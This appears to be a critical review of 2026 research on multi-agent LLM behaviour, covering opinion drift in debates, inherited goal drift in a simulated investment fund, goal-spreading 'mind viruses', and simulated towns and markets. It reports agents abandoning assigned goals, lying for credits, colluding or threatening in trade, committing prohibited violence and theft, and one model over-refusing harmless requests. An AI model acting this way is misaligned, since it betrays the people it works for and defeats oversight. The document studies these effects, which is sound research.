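In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. They told one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave each an argument for its side. As a baseline, each model also debated a copy of itself.

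To compare the debates, they turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for its topic, and looked at where each model's last message landed. Suppose the embeddings are places on a map, and model 2's debate with itself ends 10 kilometres due east of model 1's debate with itself. When the two debate each other, model 1 ends 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of its self-debate endpoint, and model 2 ends 4 kilometres west of its own.

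Here s is a model's endpoint against itself, and m is its endpoint against the other model. Double bars denote distance, and the dot product measures how much of model 1's movement is towards model 2's usual endpoint.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contraction | 1 − ‖m₁ − m₂‖ / ‖s₁ − s₂‖ | 1 − 5/10 = 50% |
| Partnerward pull on model 1, α₁ | (m₁ − s₁) · (s₂ − s₁) / ‖s₂ − s₁‖² | 3/10 = 0.3 |
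| Dominance of model 1 over model 2 | α₂ − α₁ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Off-axis drift of model 1 | ‖(m₁ − s₁) − α₁(s₂ − s₁)‖ / ‖s₂ − s₁‖ | 4/10 = 0.4 |

Over 17 pairings of seven models, the average contraction was 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 68.0%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash had the lowest, at −1.3%, which means they ended very slightly further apart than their debates with themselves did. The models also differed in how far their partners pulled them:

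| Model | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift | Drift expected from topic variation alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.650 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

Claude Haiku moved least. It pulled all five partners more than they pulled it, though with Qwen 3.5 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so it might move less with other models.

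### How much of the movement is ordinary variation

About 92% of the average drift in mixed debates is no more than a model shows when the topic changes. Ko and Geiping replaced a model's endpoint in a mixed debate with one from its debate with itself on a different topic, and the average drift was 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real mixed debates. A drift of about 0.8 therefore does not by itself show that two models often end up somewhere neither would have gone alone. Only Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 drifted clearly further in the real debates than with the substituted endpoints.

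Chance can also inflate the pull. Suppose model 1's baseline debate ended 5 kilometres north of where its debates usually end, and model 2's ended 10 kilometres east of that place. If model 1 now debates as usual, unaffected by its partner, it ends 5 kilometres south of its baseline, and the formula gives a pull of 0.2. A baseline 5 kilometres too far south would give the same 0.2, so these errors don't cancel. In 384 dimensions, most random variation is similarly at right angles to the partner's direction. The pull figures in the table are not corrected for this. Contraction is safer, since chance is about as likely to push two endpoints apart as to bring them together.

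Ko and Geiping call the regions where each model's debates with itself end "attractor-like". The debates separated by model even when neither side had a role to defend, and repeats of some debates ended in comparable regions. Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this isn't evidence of separation. The score divides the average squared distance between two sets of endpoints by the spread of one set, so it can't fall below 1 even if the two sets coincide. The silhouette score is a better measure, running from −1 to 1 and high when points lie closer to their own group than to others. It was 0.066 for endpoints grouped by model and −0.032 for endpoints grouped by topic, so the grouping by model is real but weak. The conversations were also still moving away from their opening topics at the end. A proper test of an attractor would push a conversation off course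 and check whether it came back.

An embedding reflects the style of a message as well as its content, so a short distance between two embeddings is weak evidence of shared goals. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, its bold type and its talk of ending the exchange. Grok 4.1's messages came to resemble its opponents' messages, but the two sides' stances stayed apart.

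### Stances with and without discussion

Ko and Geiping measured stances separately by asking each model, after every turn, how strongly it agreed with six statements about the topic, from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved towards neutral, whichever side they started on. Some GPT models that had to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout.

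When Ko and Geiping assigned no sides, each model settled at its own level of support, with Grok 4.1 fairly high and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. So when a model assigned to be an opponent becomes a supporter, its partner may have persuaded it, or it may have dropped its assigned role and returned to the view it would have expressed anyway.

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) used a control to separate these explanations. They gave ten agents, all running the same model, fixed personas and opinions about subsidies for electric cars. In each of 20 rounds, the agents wrote statements, read each other's and answered a survey. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1. In the control, the agents answered the same surveys without discussion.

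Newer models were not always better at holding an assigned stance. Agents were given personas firmly committed to one side, and in a control without discussion, every agent from all five models tested stayed on its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, Claude Opus 5 agents moved by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.26 in the control, and only 60% finished on the side they started on. GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved by 0.33, compared with 0.16 in the control. With the much older GPT-4.1, the two camps stayed apart, and supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91.

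The control also mattered in a more mixed panel of personas, where opinions converged during discussion for both models, but persuasion could explain only the GPT-4.1 result. The spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. GPT-4.1 agents became more divided without discussion, reaching a spread of 0.60, but ended at 0.34 with it.

The control removed both reading and writing, so the agents' own writing may explain part of their change in position. Each group used a single model, and the study covered only two economic policy questions. In any case, someone who changes their mind about subsidies after hearing good arguments may still want the same thing as before, such as cleaner air at a reasonable cost.

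The amount of change a study finds also depends on the starting point it measures from. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that, by a strict criterion, only 1.9% of personas run on GPT-4o and 6.4% of those run on a small Gemma model changed their values as they talked in simulated societies. But the criterion compares each persona's complete history with its first two conversations, so it misses any change that has already happened by then. Compared with their assigned profiles, many personas with moderate values moved towards traditional and survival-oriented values.

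A single exchange can change a model's judgement. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open-weight models label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's label and explanation and asked again. They scored how much its probability of giving each label shifted, from 0 (no influence) to 1. Most scores were above 0.5.

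Across models and tasks, influence scores varied nearly twice as much between listeners as between speakers. A model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether it would yield. Gemma 27B gave the same label ten times out of ten for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet its average influence score as a listener was 0.89. Larger models did not reliably resist smaller ones, and sometimes a peer's disagreement made a model more attached to its own label. The pairing also mattered, since GPT-OSS 20B yielded less to other models than to a copy of itself, while Llama 70B yielded more. Yielding on a label may be sensible and doesn't require a change of goal, but these results suggest that forecasting should start with tests of the listener.

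### Conversations without a task

In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude talking freely to each other tended to drift into effusive gratitude and abstract spiritual language, a pattern it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for this attractor in seven newer or smaller models. For each model, they ran five conversations in which two copies exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that left them free to explore. A judge model sorted the stages of each conversation into six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss.

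Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The state therefore occurs in models from several companies, though models from the same company can differ. The copies had no conflicting goals, so this isn't a collision, but it shows how some pairs behave without a task. Interrupting them with a practical question would show whether they leave the state.

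These conversations affected later answers on unrelated subjects. With the transcript still in context, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek gave many more safe answers to a set of harmful requests. Safety improved more after conversations that reached bliss than after those that didn't, but the two groups came largely from different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the improvement. Grok became overly cautious, refusing about six times as many harmless requests as before.

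### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

For *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a definite task. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund, with instructions to maximise profit. Every stock served either profit or the environment, never both, and stakeholders kept sending emails about the fund's environmental harm. The researchers measured drift from the fund's holdings:

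drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

A fund with $70 million in profitable stocks and $30 million in environmental ones has a drift of 0.3. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, while the newer models' drift stayed at or very near zero.

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the emails, generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return the fund to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently succeeded.

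These scores combine a manager's goal with the fund's results, because a new manager inherits the old portfolio. The gap between goal and results was clearest in a related test, in which GPT-4o mini had to minimise emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Many of its successors put all their new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones they had inherited. They seem to have pursued profit in new purchases while the fund still reflected the old goal. When the environmental phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the drift to zero within ten steps.

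Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini's performance went from imperfect to consistent, but most other models improved little or not at all. Unclear instructions are also a weaker explanation for the drift in Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because these models took new actions in the wrong direction.

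A model's obedience to its system prompt in a direct test poorly predicted how it would respond to a misleading history. Menon and colleagues gave agents a profit goal in the system prompt and an environmental goal in the next message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the later message, but they switched goals without trouble when the researchers replaced the system prompt itself halfway through a run.

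Inherited drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to put the sickest first, nearly every model returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. These agents only had to sort a queue, with fewer tools and choices than in the fund setting. Agents in both settings chose between two clear goals, and the main takeover test used a single transcript, so the results give little idea of how often inherited drift would occur in ordinary work.

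Unlike GPT-4o mini, the agents studied in *Mind Viruses* (2026) deliberately try to convert others. The researchers gave one agent a new goal in its system prompt, and it spread the goal by messaging the other agents. In some runs, recipients stopped working on their task and pursued the new goal instead. Recipients also recorded the goal in their memory files, which the researchers used to count infections. These notes are better evidence that an agent's held goal changed than a shift in style or stance, because the agent can consult them after the messages stop. Clearing the messages but leaving the notes would directly test whether the held goal had changed.

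Harmless goals spread across all the models tested, but harmful ones spread less easily. In a comparison of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, harmful goals generally spread only among the Gemini agents. More capable models may resist harmful goals better, although the models also differed in other ways.

### A town with four kinds of model

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools, and they had to obtain energy to survive. The rules prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for hitting, stealing and burning down buildings. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived.

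| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, and call this "normative drift". Their main evidence is the tenfold fall in Grok's violations. The increase for Claude rests on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, which is too few to show that being among worse-behaved agents changed its behavior.

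Grok's violation rate may have fallen for reasons other than a change in what its agents wanted. Its own town died out within four days, so the rate there covers only a short and desperate period. Agents surrounded by violent neighbours also have more reason to retaliate. Moving a Grok agent from the mixed town into a town of other Grok agents would help distinguish between these explanations. Even agents running the same model behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while the third committed three.

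Each town's figures come from a single run. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, reports that the numbers varied between runs but the broad pattern stayed the same. heise's *Research simulation* gives more than 350 crimes for the mixed town, so the published totals differ.

The Claude town had the most confirmed deception, despite having no recorded violent acts or property crimes. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits, which agents needed to keep running, and found 18 cases in that town of agents begging for credits by falsely claiming they had none left. In the mixed town, Gemini agents were responsible for 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions and Claude agents for none. Being mixed with other models may have made the two Claude agents more honest, if it affected their honesty at all.

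*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also links deception to circumstances. Its agents traded on behalf of separate owners, and 12.6% of their emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs and were associated with shortages and the other party's behaviour, but a model's performance did not predict how many it sent. An agent that starts lying when supplies run low may still have the same goal but find honest means less effective.

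### Navigators and diverters

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simplified New York in which 150 navigator agents tried to reach assigned destinations while 100 diverter agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. The navigators couldn't tell which agents were diverters. All the agents started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers retrained both sides over ten rounds.

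The navigators' success rate rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the last round. The proportion that visited a billboard was lowest in round eight, at 70.7%. Throughout the experiment, navigators refused more than 90% of the diverters' immediate suggestions, but most visited a billboard anyway. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to delayed or indirect influence.

The evidence for that explanation is thin, because a navigator counted as diverted if it visited a billboard at any point, even one it would have passed anyway. A city without diverters would give a baseline. Three judge models also had trouble recognising manipulation in the navigators' paths. Their agreement was only 0.204 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.648 for whether a path was directed towards its destination. A navigator that detours past a billboard and then continues to its destination has kept its goal, so the experiment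 mostly measures interference with outcomes.

### Small economies that jump between outcomes

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published predictions before running experiments with Claude Opus 4.8. In one experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The reward peaked at position 12, at 12 times a number g, and fell to zero at position 0. Position 0 carried a bonus, γ, representing an overseer's attempt to draw agents there. Agents also received a small reward for sharing a position with their neighbours.

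Qian tested a theory in which the population stays spread out and shifts gradually as g or γ changes. The theory required the variance of the agents' positions to be at least 5.31, but in 72 runs the variance never rose above 4.85, and its median was zero. Whenever γ was larger than 12g, all the agents went to position 0. When 12g was larger, they usually gathered at or near position 12.

Near the boundary, chance could decide the outcome. With γ at 6 and g at 0.7, the reward at position 12 was 8.4, and the agents gathered near it in seven of eight runs. In the eighth they stayed close to position 0, although the reward there was lower. Raising γ by 0.5 did not help the overseer. Lowering g by 0.5 cut the reward at position 12 to 2.4, and the agents went to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian labels this last comparison exploratory because the published predictions did not cover it.

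Qian calls the spread of positions "goal dispersion", but all the agents faced the same payoffs and presumably all wanted to earn as much as possible. They agreed on a position much as the agents in the naming experiments agreed on a letter. An agent that only compared 12g with γ would also switch abruptly, so the sharp boundary is less surprising than the run in which the group stayed at the worse position. The experiment used only one model in a very small economy.

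In a second experiment, one agent came to dominate the others without any change in goals. Three agents bet against each other on a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that they observed through sensors with error rates of 0, 10 and 25%. The agent with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. In two of the four usable runs where the agents had identical information, their final wealth still differed substantially, because agents often bet everything and one unlucky bet could ruin them permanently.

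A group's history can matter as well as its current incentives. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a belief was harder to dislodge from a population of agents than to keep out. A simple prior belief could make an agent accept almost anything its peers told it, or accept nothing. Two groups that behave alike may therefore respond differently to the same newcomer. Similarly, *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) found that groups with similar levels of cooperation but different shared expectations responded differently when hostile agents joined.
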